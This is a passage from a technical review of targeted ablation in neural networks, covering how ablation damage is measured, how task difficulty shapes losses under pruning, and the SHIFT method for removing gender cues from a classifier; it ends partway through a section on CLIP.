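# How much collateral damage targeted ablation tolerates as task difficulty grows

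## What ablation removes and how its damage is measured

Ablation is an experiment in which a researcher switches off part of a trained neural network, leaves the rest as it was and records how the network's behaviour changes. Most researchers use it to find out what a part does. But if certain parts of a network carry something its developers do not want, such as a tendency to guess a person's job from their gender, switching those parts off may remove it. This second use is called targeted ablation, a term that appears in the subtitle of *Circuit Breaking* (2023).

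Parts of a network seldom do only one job, so ablating everything that resembles the unwanted property usually removes some useful parts too. Whether the network still works afterwards depends partly on the task, since it may still manage an easy task after an ablation that makes it fail a hard one. It also depends on redundancy. If several parts can support the same behaviour, the network can lose many of them and still work. But some of the redundant parts may support the unwanted property, so that property may also survive in a network that still performs well.

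### Components and the residual stream

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off on its own. Most of the experiments on language models use transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer turns each word or word fragment of its input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and an MLP block, which uses simple units called neurons to process each position separately.

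Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how every head and every MLP block takes its input from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each adds its own term to the sum.

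This makes ablation easy to carry out. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each component's output by a gate before it enters the stream. The gate is 1 for a component that stays and 0 for one that is removed, and the learned weights do not change. Removing a component eliminates its direct influence on the answer, along with whatever later layers would have computed from its output. Later components sometimes change their output in a way that offsets part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

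Components vary widely in size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models that each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Another kind of component is the feature, a direction in the network's internal activity that tends to represent one thing. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activity as a sum of a few such directions. In the small model that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied, this reconstruction left 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in activity unexplained, and ablating features cannot remove any part of the unwanted property that lies in that remainder.

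### The value that takes a component's place

Ablating a component means replacing its output, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The choice of reference inputs matters because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean and resample ablation delete the information that differs across those inputs and preserve what is constant. This helps when studying one language task without disturbing grammar in general. It is a problem when trying to remove a property, since a property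 present in every reference input would stay in the average and survive the ablation.

Zero has a different problem, which is that it can add a strong signal when the aim is to remove one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron has the value 3 when a statement is true and 5 when it is false. During training, the later layers have only received values around 3 to 5. The value that carries no signal is the midpoint, 4. Zero lies on the "true" side of that midpoint, at four times the usual distance, so zeroing the neuron sends a strong "true" signal for every statement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) defines the dose of an ablation as 2(m − v)/Δ, where m is the midpoint of the values for a matched pair of prompts, v is the replacement value, and Δ is the partner prompt's value minus the prompt's own. A dose of +1 is the intact network, 0 is no signal, and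 −1 is the opposite signal. In the invented example, zero gives +4 for true statements and −4 for false ones. Mean ablation gives 0 if the reference set has equal numbers of both. Resample ablation gives +1 or −1, depending on which input supplied the value, so half of the draws change nothing.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguished two ways a replacement value does harm. Deletion removes the component's information. Spoofing inserts false or incoherent information, which may push later layers into states that never arose in training. To estimate how much of the measured damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that damages the network's performance least. This constant carries no more information about the input than zero does, so any extra damage from zero must come from the value itself. They tested this on GPT-2 small,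 an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the least harmful constant did only 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation. This suggests that most of the damage measured by zero-ablating a single component can be an artefact of the replacement value.

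It is unclear how far this carries over to other networks, because results differ between them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models. In the five whose typical activations were close to zero, the two methods produced nearly identical patterns of damage, with correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2 XL, where typical values were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.54. The two methods also nearly agreed in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where removing the same five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with means. In convolutional image classifiers, the order can reverse. An appendix to *On the importance of single directions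 for generalization* (2018) reports that zeros did significantly less damage than means in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

Resample ablation always replaces a component's value with one the component really takes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled option for that reason. The paper also notes that mean ablation inserts the average value once, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different insertions. Its weakness for targeted removal is that a random draw can bring the unwanted signal back in.

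### Three measurements and four outcomes

The obvious way to measure an ablation's effect is to check how much of the unwanted property it removed. Marks and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. After they ablated the features they judged irrelevant to profession, the figure fell to 54.0 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

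That number does not measure what else the network lost. Collateral damage is the loss, caused by removing the unwanted property, of abilities the network should keep. In the biography case, that ability was recognising the profession, and accuracy on it rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent because gender had been interfering. Further training then brought it to 93.1 per cent. The net gain may well have hidden some loss of useful features, so an improvement after ablation does not prove that only the unwanted property was removed.

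Removing any large set of components does some harm, so a fair measure of collateral damage needs a comparison. One option is to ablate a random set of the same size and type. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on the mathematics problems by about 6 per cent, give or take 6, against roughly 40 for the five chosen heads. Li and Subramani compared across tasks instead. They looked for the circuit behind each of six tasks, meaning the set of components most responsible for it, and ablated every circuit in turn. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when one of the other five is ablated. With whole heads and MLP blocks as components, the gap was 0.7 points under one search method and 5.4 under another, so ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's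 own. With single neurons, the gap was 29.4 and 26.8 points.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for neurons in larger models. For each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, they ablated the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most. This lowered performance by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. (The model-by-model figures in their supplement average to 23.5 and 2.7.) Ablating so few neurons can evidently spare distant abilities, but it does much more damage to abilities close to the target, which matters when the ability to be removed is closely related to one worth keeping.

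Ablation can also damage tasks it was not meant to affect. In one experiment from *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), two tasks required a hidden variable and a control task with the same format did not. Zero ablation of one MLP block did not change performance on the two tasks but lowered the control task's score by 22 points. The zero ablation alone cannot establish whether the control task relied on the block's computation or was merely disrupted by the zeros.

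A network that passes the removal test may still be able to produce the property another way, because the test covers only its own prompts and the network's current state. Suppose either of two components, A and B, can supply a person's gender, but B contributes only when A is inactive. Ablating A alone changes nothing because B takes over, and ablating B alone changes nothing because B was already inactive. Testing one component at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither matters. Further checks include rewording the prompts, searching the ablated network again, and retraining it briefly to see how fast the property returns. Unlearning, the wider effort to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or abilities, faces the same problem.

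Removal and collateral damage together allow four outcomes, and each of them has more than one explanation.

- The property is gone and the ability remains. This is the result everyone wants. It could mean that the search found the right components and that they did little else. It could also mean that the removal test was too narrow or the ability test too easy, or that the property is dormant in components that nothing in the test activated.
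- The property is gone and so is the ability. The two may share components, a condition called entanglement. Or the search may have been too generous, or the replacement value may have broken the network. The disappearance of the property then counts for little, because a network that produces gibberish has no gender bias either.
- The property is still there and the ability remains. Either the search picked components that do not matter much, or it found real carriers and others took over from them. Redundancy would account for both halves of this result at once.
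- The property is still there and the ability is gone. The search probably found components that matter to everything, such as the MLP blocks that all of Li and Subramani's circuits had in common in one of their models. A harmful replacement value can produce the same pattern.

### Deciding what resembles the property

To find components that match an unwanted property, researchers use correlation, causal effect or human judgement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used correlation, comparing each unit's activity on grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence and selecting the units with the largest difference. This method takes little compute, but a component may be active whenever the property is present without helping to produce it.

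A causal score measures how much the network's output changes when a researcher alters a component. Computing this one component at a time is slow, so Han and colleagues, like many others, used a gradient to estimate it for every neuron at once, then checked the estimates with real ablations. The estimates are sensitive to method. When Li and Subramani ran two such methods on the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and MLP blocks shared only 23 per cent of the components that either method picked. One of the methods, applied to two different tasks, gave circuits with 56 per cent in common. Causal scores also miss spare components, such as the idle component B, which scores zero because it has no effect in the intact network. A correlational search might flag B if it holds information about gender without using it.

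Human judgement is usually the last filter. Marks and colleagues first kept the 67 features with a large estimated causal effect on the classifier, then looked at the text that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. This works only if people can interpret the components. When Marks and colleagues tried it with neurons, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

Correlational and causal scores are matters of degree, so researchers have to choose a threshold for selecting components to ablate. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 components, 20 carry the property. A strict threshold selects 15 components, of which 11 are carriers and 4 are not, and misses the other nine carriers. A looser threshold selects 60, of which 17 are carriers and 43 are not. A threshold low enough to catch all 20 carriers selects 250 components, a quarter of the network, and 230 of them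 are not carriers. The number of missed carriers can also be misleading. If the carriers are redundant, the three missed by the middle threshold may be enough to keep the property at full strength.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results show the same trade-off in real models, although they targeted grammatical ability rather than something unwanted. Ablating the top 0.5 per cent of units for a grammatical rule lowered accuracy on that rule by 5.3 points on average, against 1.0 for random units. Ablating the top 1 per cent lowered it by 7.6 points, against 1.7. Ablating the top 5 per cent lowered it by 15.2 points, but ablating as many random units reduced it by 12.7, so more than four fifths of the damage came from the size of the cut rather than the choice of units.

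### How difficulty changes the measured loss

Studies measure task difficulty by how similar the classes are, how many steps a solution takes, or how much training data the network had, and these measures are hard to compare. Difficulty also affects accuracy scores through arithmetic alone, which is useful to know before comparing the studies' results. The following invented example shows this effect.

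Suppose a network chooses between two answers. Its decision margin is its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, so it is correct whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose also that the margin across a task's questions is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean μ, which is large for easy tasks and small for hard ones. Accuracy is then Φ(μ), the share of a standard normal distribution below μ, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Now suppose an ablation halves μ on every task.

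| Mean margin before and after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1.5 | 99.9 | 93.3 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 84.1 | 69.1 | 15 | 44 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 4 | 50 |

The ablation does the same thing to the network each time, but the measured loss depends on the task's difficulty. On the easy task, most of the damage doesn't show up in accuracy because the network has margin to spare. The loss peaks at about 16 percentage points, on a task where the intact network scores about 91 per cent. On the hardest task, the loss in points is small again because the network has little above-chance accuracy to lose. The share of above-chance accuracy lost, however, keeps growing as the task gets harder and levels off at one half.

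On the hardest task, ablation removes half of the network's accuracy above chance, yet the points column makes that task look the most tolerant of ablation. Dividing the loss by the intact accuracy, as Li and Subramani do in their measure of a circuit's importance, does not correct this, because it gives a loss of only 7 per cent on that task. They had the same difficulty with a model whose accuracy stayed near chance through most of its training, and found the measure hard to interpret.

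Assuming that ablation halves the margin on every task can understate the damage to hard tasks. A hard task that uses more components than an easy one may lose more than half its margin from the same ablation. But if it uses entirely different components, the ablation may not affect it.

A small loss of accuracy on each step can become a large loss on a task with many steps. Suppose an ablation lowers the accuracy of each step from 99 to 95 per cent, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one wrong step spoils the answer. A one-step task then loses 4 points. On a ten-step task, accuracy falls from about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰) to about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), a loss of about 30 points. The loss peaks at about 54 points, at around 40 steps, and then shrinks as the intact network starts to fail as well. Real steps are rarely independent. A network that can detect and correct its own errors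 will lose less than this, unless the ablation has also damaged its ability to detect them.

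## Pruning and noise in networks trained on easy and hard classification tasks

A hard task can lose more accuracy than an easy one even if an ablation does the same thing to both. Researchers have to vary the difficulty and keep the damage the same to find out whether hard tasks are more fragile than this effect alone implies. Most experiments that do this use pruning, which sets individual weights to zero. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units, so it is much smaller than a component, and a single neuron can have hundreds. The most common method, magnitude pruning, starts with the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least.

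### Telling 0 from 7 and 7 from 9

*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues, August 2025) compares small image classifiers trained on easy and hard tasks. Each network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and a single hidden layer of 64 units, and learned to tell two classes apart. The images came from MNIST, which contains 70,000 handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 pictures of clothing.

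They measured difficulty by how alike the two classes look, using a standard image-similarity score to compute a distance between classes that is zero for identical images. For digits, the easy task was 0 against 7 (distance 0.87) and the hard task was 7 against 9 (0.71). For clothing, the easy task was dresses against pullovers (0.97) and the hard task was dresses against trousers (0.74). They described the easy pairs as the most dissimilar available, but their chart of distances has several clothing pairs at 0.99, including trousers and pullovers. The gap between the easy and hard pairs is still wide, so this matters little. A bigger problem is that visual similarity is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Few people would agree that shirts and T-shirts (0.91) are much easier to separate than dresses and trousers, as this measure implies.

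They trained 100 networks per task from different random starting weights, then damaged them in five ways without retraining. Before the damage, the digit networks scored 99.7 per cent on the easy pair and 98.7 per cent on the hard one, so they classified almost all the digits correctly even on the hard task.

Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy much faster in the hard-task networks than in the easy-task ones, for both digits and clothing. The gap was wider when Jankowski and colleagues reduced every weight to its sign, +1 or −1. The network that distinguished 0 from 7 lost only a little accuracy, while the one that distinguished 7 from 9 fell to about 50 per cent, the chance level. If this had halved both networks' decision margins, they would have scored roughly 92 and 87 per cent. The hard-task network must therefore have lost nearly all of its margin, and the easy-task network much less.

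Pruning then partly reversed the collapse. With the smallest weights removed and only the signs of the rest kept, the hard-task network stayed near chance until pruning reached a certain level, and then its accuracy rose sharply. At some pruning levels, it was more accurate than the equally pruned network that had kept its full weights.

The easy-task networks also tolerated more random noise in their weights than the hard-task ones. In the sign-only networks, noise much smaller than the typical spread of the weights had no effect on accuracy, moderate noise raised it, and noise much larger than the spread brought it close to chance. Flipping the signs of some of the smallest weights also raised accuracy, so Jankowski and colleagues concluded that the noise had helped by flipping those signs.

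In the last experiment, the researchers shuffled the connections in seven ways. Accuracy held up best when weights changed places only with others of the same sign, so every connection kept its sign. When they moved the positive connections around, keeping the number of positive connections at each unit the same, accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that signs matter more than sizes. That conclusion needs qualifying for hard tasks, because shuffling the sizes hurt accuracy on similar-looking pairs of digits about as much as discarding the sizes did. Across all pairs, the accuracy losses from the two treatments had a rank correlation of 0.96.

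Jankowski and colleagues then proposed these losses as a new measure of task difficulty that doesn't require images. Using this measure as evidence that networks trained on hard tasks are fragile would be circular, since it defines a hard task as one whose network is fragile. Other measures of difficulty do not always agree with it, as four of the digit pairs show.

| Digits | Visual distance | Intact accuracy (%) | After reducing weights to signs |
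|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0.84 | 99.90 | Very little change |
| 0 and 7 | 0.87 | 99.70 | Small drop |
| 1 and 7 | 0.73 | 99.49 | About 50% |
| 7 and 9 | 0.71 | 98.70 | About 50% |

Measured by intact accuracy, separating 1 and 7 is easy. Networks did it more accurately than they separated 0 and 8 (99.36 per cent), yet the 1-and-7 network collapsed completely. In these four cases visual similarity predicts the collapse better than the intact error rate does, so the safest reading is that networks are fragile when separating classes that look alike.

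### Why similar classes leave less slack

Slack is how much a network can lose before its performance drops. Similar classes can leave less slack, one reason being that few pixels distinguish them. The digits 7 and 9, for example, share most of their ink, but errors in the weights on the pixels that don't distinguish them still affect the score.

Suppose every image has 100 dark pixels and a network adds up one weight for each. In an easy pair, 64 of those pixels are distinctive, and each adds 0.1 to the score for the right answer. In a hard pair, only 16 are distinctive. The remaining pixels have weights of zero, so the right answer's margin is 6.4 in the easy pair and 1.6 in the hard one. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added to every weight, all 100 dark pixels contribute noise, and the margin shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 (0.2 × √100). On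 average over many draws of the noise, 99.9 per cent of the easy answers remain correct, but only 79 per cent of the hard ones do.

A similar argument could explain the collapse after reducing weights to signs. Imagine a unit with 84 weights of size 0.2 and 700 of size 0.01. The 84 large weights make up 71 per cent of the unit's total weight. Once every weight has size 1, they make up only 11 per cent, and the other 700 dominate. If the two classes share most of their dark pixels, those 700 weights add nearly the same amount to the score for both. The network then tends to give the same answer to every image, which is right about half the time. Pruning the small weights first would prevent this, and flipping some of their signs could make them cancel out.

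This account is an inference from the results that Jankowski and colleagues did not test directly, but it fits the collapse, the recovery after pruning and the benefit of flipped signs. They also checked a simpler explanation, that hard tasks produce a different spread of weights. The spread was narrower for the easy task in digits but wider for the easy task in clothing, so this difference cannot explain why the hard-task networks were more fragile in both.

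### Networks that lose most of their weights and still work

A month earlier, Kumar (2025) had reported much smaller losses from a similar experiment in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*. Kumar trained networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 64 units on five pairs of digits, from 0 and 1 (the easiest) to 4 and 9 (the hardest), and pruned them without retraining. For 0 and 1, most networks showed no discernible loss even after losing 99 per cent of their weights. For 4 and 9, the loss was still only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger losses were rare, and mostly affected networks that had barely enough units for their task and had lost more than 95 per cent of their weights.

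In both studies the harder pair loses more, but the size of the gap differs. Differences in training may partly explain this. Kumar trained networks for 100 passes through the data, while Jankowski and colleagues used at most 10 passes and a different training algorithm. Kumar also used only three random starts per task, so small differences between the pairs may be due to chance.

Kumar found that difficulty had a clearer effect on how many hidden units a network needed to learn the task. Four were enough for 0 and 1, whereas 1 and 7, or 5 and 6, took about 10 for stable training, and 4 and 9 took between 12 and 24. These figures are for networks that had few units from the start. A network trained with 64 may have spread the task over all of them, so removing 40 afterwards could do serious damage, even though 24 units are enough to learn the hardest pair.

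Kumar found further evidence of this when he inspected three of the pruned networks. Every hidden unit was still active on at least some images after he had removed 95 per cent of the weights. Each unit would have kept about 39 of its 784 input connections on average. Because pruning had removed connections from every unit without eliminating any units, these networks' tolerance of pruning is weak evidence of how many whole units they could lose.

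Tolerance of pruning also does not prove that the networks were redundant. In *Depth Fragility and Skeletal Universality* (2026), Nguyen, Ha Pham and colleagues found that three architectures stayed near their original accuracy of about 89 per cent until magnitude pruning had removed 85 to 95 per cent of the weights. They attributed this to a small set of large weights that accounts for most of the networks' accuracy. On that view, most of the removed weights contributed little. A network can lose either such weights or duplicates with little effect on accuracy, but only duplicates can take over when the originals are removed.

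How much pruning a network tolerates also depends on the pruning rule. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) studied recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. They chose eight tasks that require abilities such as working memory and estimating time intervals. They left out simpler decision tasks partly because networks solved them so easily that differences between pruning rules would not show.

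Networks still performed well above chance after magnitude pruning removed 60 per cent of their recurrent connections, but at 80 per cent they were at or near chance. Another rule, noise-prune, estimates whether a connection is redundant from how its two units fluctuate together. It removes connections at random, with probabilities based on that estimate, and strengthens those that remain. Between 10 and 80 per cent pruning, networks retained on average 17 percentage points more of their original accuracy under noise-prune than under magnitude pruning. Strengthening the remaining connections was essential to this advantage, and adding both that step and random selection to a rule based on weight size alone greatly improved it too. Part of the damage from ordinary pruning therefore probably comes from weakening the total signal that each unit receives, so a failure at 80 per cent does not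 show that the network had too few connections left to do the task.

### The small weights of language models

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues had already studied difficulty and pruning in language models in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023). The name compares small weights to DNA that biologists once considered useless. The team hypothesized that the small weights a model acquires in pretraining, its initial training on general text, hold knowledge that difficult tasks need. They tested this on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and on 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the chatbot Vicuna, which are small by current standards.

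They varied difficulty within a task in four ways. For RoBERTa, they reduced the number of examples used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. For Vicuna, they increased the answer options from two to four, lengthened or removed the passage in which the model had to find an answer, and cut the worked examples in the prompt from five to none. They also compared tasks with one another, ranking them by how far the model fell short of human scores, and compared multiple-choice questions with factual questions that had no options.

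On the easier versions, the models could usually lose 10 to 15 per cent of their weights without a significant drop in performance. With five worked examples, for instance, Vicuna's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not fall until more than 14 per cent of its weights were removed. With no worked examples, removing that many lowered its score. The drop in performance grew with difficulty in all six comparisons. The same pattern appeared with two pruning methods that were more elaborate, and these helped the easier tasks more than the harder ones.

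Some of the six comparisons are more convincing than others. Yin and colleagues divided each loss by the model's intact score and did not correct for guessing, which distorts the comparison between two and four options. If a model scored 60 per cent with two options and 45 per cent with four, falling to chance would mean losing 17 per cent of its score in the first case and 44 per cent in the second. The four-option task would look more fragile even if the model had lost all of its knowledge in both cases. The experiment with worked examples avoids this problem because the chance score stays the same.

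The distortion partly works against the hypothesis in the comparison between tasks. Vicuna scored 36.4 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions and the hardest of the three tasks, so falling to chance would remove only 31 per cent of its score. On HellaSwag, a medium-difficulty test of everyday situations, falling to chance would remove 58 per cent. Performance still declined more on the harder tasks, which is better evidence for the hypothesis than the option counts provide.

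The result for fine-tuning data measures something slightly different because RoBERTa trained on the task after pruning. With fewer examples, it had less opportunity to make up for what it had lost. The greater damage with little data may therefore reflect slower recovery rather than greater use of the small weights in the harder version.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether further training could undo the damage. They pruned RoBERTa's small weights and then let them grow back during fine-tuning, but performance remained below that of a model that had kept them. In another version, they froze the small weights at their pretrained values and trained only the rest. Performance did not fall on easier tasks with 90 per cent of the weights frozen, or on harder ones with up to 70 per cent frozen. Performance evidently depended more on the small weights' pretrained values than on being able to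 adjust them.

They called the loss irreversible, which is stronger than the experiment supports. Fine-tuning on one task cannot be expected to replace what a model learned from a vast amount of general text, and a second round of pretraining might. Their proposed explanation was that pruning for a hard task moves the model out of the region of good solutions that the intact model reaches. To check this, they blended the weights of a fine-tuned intact model with those of a fine-tuned pruned one in varying proportions. The error of the blends stayed low for easy tasks and rose substantially for hard ones. (Their text counts RTE, a test of logical inference, as easy, although their own table rates it harder than QNLI, the task they paired it with.)

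They claimed that quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, does not separate easy tasks from hard ones in this way, but their figures can be read differently. For pruning, the rank correlation between the amount of compression and the loss was at least 0.975 at every difficulty level. For quantisation, it rose with difficulty, from 0.32 to 0.80 as they lengthened and then removed the passage, and from 0.67 to 0.87 as they added answer options. Quantisation did less damage than pruning, and did it less regularly, but it still harmed the harder versions more consistently than the easier ones.

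### When damage improves accuracy

Pruning or noise sometimes improves performance on hard tasks, which is odd if those tasks really leave less room for damage. Most of the gains in Jankowski and colleagues' experiments are not exceptions, because they occurred in networks whose weights had already been reduced to their signs. Pruning, noise and sign flips were repairing that earlier damage. The sign-only network that outperformed its full-weight counterpart did so after both had lost the same share of their connections. Setting its remaining weights to a size of 1 may have helped in the same way that strengthening connections helped Senthil and Chaudhuri's networks.

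Kumar's results are a better test, because he pruned intact networks. Several of them improved slightly at moderate to high levels of pruning, particularly on the harder pairs, and Kumar suggested that pruning had removed weights fitted to chance features of the training images. This is compatible with networks having fewer weights to spare on hard tasks, because a network could contain some harmful weights and still need most of the rest. Its accuracy would then rise a little before it fell. But with three random starts per task, the gains could also be due to chance, and Senthil and Chaudhuri never saw pruning improve overall performance.

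Kumar pruned weights by magnitude alone, without targeting an unwanted property, and accuracy still sometimes rose. Researchers should therefore compare any improvement after targeted ablation with the result of a control ablation of the same size, as they would for a loss.

### From small weights to unwanted properties

Magnitude pruning removes weights that are likely to be unimportant, whereas targeted ablation removes components that appear to have a function. A network that can lose the smallest 95 per cent of its weights may not tolerate losing even 5 per cent of its components if it relies on them. The choice of what to remove mattered greatly in Senthil and Chaudhuri's networks, where removing even a small share of connections at random brought performance close to chance.

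The effect of damage also depends on where it occurs. Jankowski and colleagues also damaged six layers of DistilBERT, a language model with about 65 million parameters, one at a time, and tested it on finding names in text. The early layers were the most fragile, while the deepest could lose the magnitudes of their weights with almost no effect. They used only one task in this experiment, so it cannot show whether the deep layers would matter more on a harder one.

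The image studies also trained a separate network for each task. The network for 7 and 9 may be fragile because of how it learned, and its fragility does not show how a network that could do both tasks would be affected by losing parts that both tasks use. Yin and colleagues came closer to testing this when they removed the same weights from a single model, Vicuna, and tested it on easier and harder versions of the same questions. But they were not trying to remove an unwanted property, so they measured only the effect on abilities worth keeping.

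## Removing unwanted cues from classifiers

A classifier can learn a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data, such as the background of a photograph. These cues are convenient for studying targeted ablation because researchers can build test sets in which the cue points to a wrong answer. If the ablation works, accuracy should rise on the examples where the cue used to mislead the classifier. A drop in accuracy on other examples may be collateral damage.

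### SHIFT, step by step

Marks and colleagues applied SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to their classifier of professors and nurses. They designed the method for cases where the training data doesn't distinguish the unwanted cue from the task. In the training biographies, gender always matched profession, so a classifier that had learned only gender would have made no mistakes on them.

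They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. For each biography they averaged the model's internal activity near its last layer over all the words, then trained a simple linear classifier on that average. The language model itself did not change. SHIFT then had four steps:

1. Select the features with a large estimated effect on the classifier, which here numbered 67.
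2. Have a person judge each feature from the text that activates it and the words whose probability changes most when it is missing. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so it went on the list for removal. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN", so it stayed.
3. Set the 55 features on the list to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

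These steps use no gender labels and no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Those biographies appear only in the final test, which has equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group it gets wrong most often.

| Classifier | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
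| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retrained classifier provides the best evidence about collateral damage. Retraining adjusted only the linear classifier, so it could not restore anything the ablation had deleted from the language model. Since accuracy after retraining matched the oracle's, most of the information about profession must have survived. The worst group gained 13 points from retraining, which suggests that the old classifier's weights no longer suited their altered input.

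Retraining also tested whether the gender information was gone. Using gender still improved accuracy on the biased biographies, so if gender had remained easy to detect, the classifier could have learned to use it again. Instead, its answers matched gender slightly less often than before.

The two comparison methods that used gender labels had an advantage over SHIFT, because Marks and colleagues chose the components with the largest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced test set itself. The neurons still did much worse than SHIFT, probably because each one mixes gender with other things. The features matched SHIFT's average accuracy but fell 13 points short in the worst group. Some of them may also have helped identify professions, and a person reading the text that activated them would have kept those.

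### A task that single words can solve

Many of the 67 features respond to single words, such as "he" or a woman's first name. In later experiments on the same model, ablating only the 10 features found immediately after the embedding layer, before any other layer has processed the words, gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent in the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 per cent overall and 58.5 per cent in the worst group. Ablating either set alone achieved most of the improvement in average accuracy, presumably because the later features get much of their information about gender from the earlier ones.

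Sparse autoencoders were unnecessary for this task. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies, then training a classifier on an early layer of the same model, gave 93.7 per cent accuracy and 89.2 per cent in the worst group. With a different language model, a classifier using only the embeddings reached 92.7 per cent after the gendered words were deleted.

In the SHIFT experiment, identifying someone's profession was as easy as identifying their gender. Words such as "nursing" and "university" identify the profession, and different words identify gender. An ablation could therefore remove the gender cues and leave the profession cues intact. SHIFT's low collateral damage is weak evidence about what happens when either the ability being kept or the cue being removed depends on combining information from many words.

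Samuel Marks, one of SHIFT's inventors, accepted the objection but distinguished two things such an experiment can test. One is whether SHIFT works as intended. The ablation could have left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn it, but it did not. The other is whether SHIFT beats simpler methods, and deleting gendered words worked just as well.

Marks also warned that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it would fail on the same harder tasks as word deletion, so he cautioned against defending SHIFT by arguing that nothing suggests it would. He considered the results without the embedding features very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. SHIFT's one remaining advantage is that it can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know about a cue before deleting the words that express it.

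A harder test would need a cue that no list of words can capture, a kept ability that depends on what the later layers compute, and simpler alternatives for comparison. The hardest cases are probably those in which the cue closely resembles the ability. Suppose developers train a classifier to recognise true statements, using only statements that people can check. A classifier that recognises what people believe would do equally well in training. Marks expected the inspection step to fail completely in this case, because a person would struggle to tell a feature for "true" from a feature for "people think this is true".

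### Labelling the heads of an image model

Background is a less obvious cue to remove than gendered words because it can fill most of an image. Researchers often study it with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and classifiers tend to fail when a waterbird appears on land or a landbird on water.

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) tried to remove this cue from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and sentences into lists of numbers that it can compare directly. It can classify a bird without being trained on the task, by checking whether the image is closer to a sentence about a waterbird or one about a landbird.

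CLIP's final representation of an image is a sum of contributions from the model's components, as in the residual stream of a language model. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the attention heads in the last four layers have most of the effect on the result. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks with their averages lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

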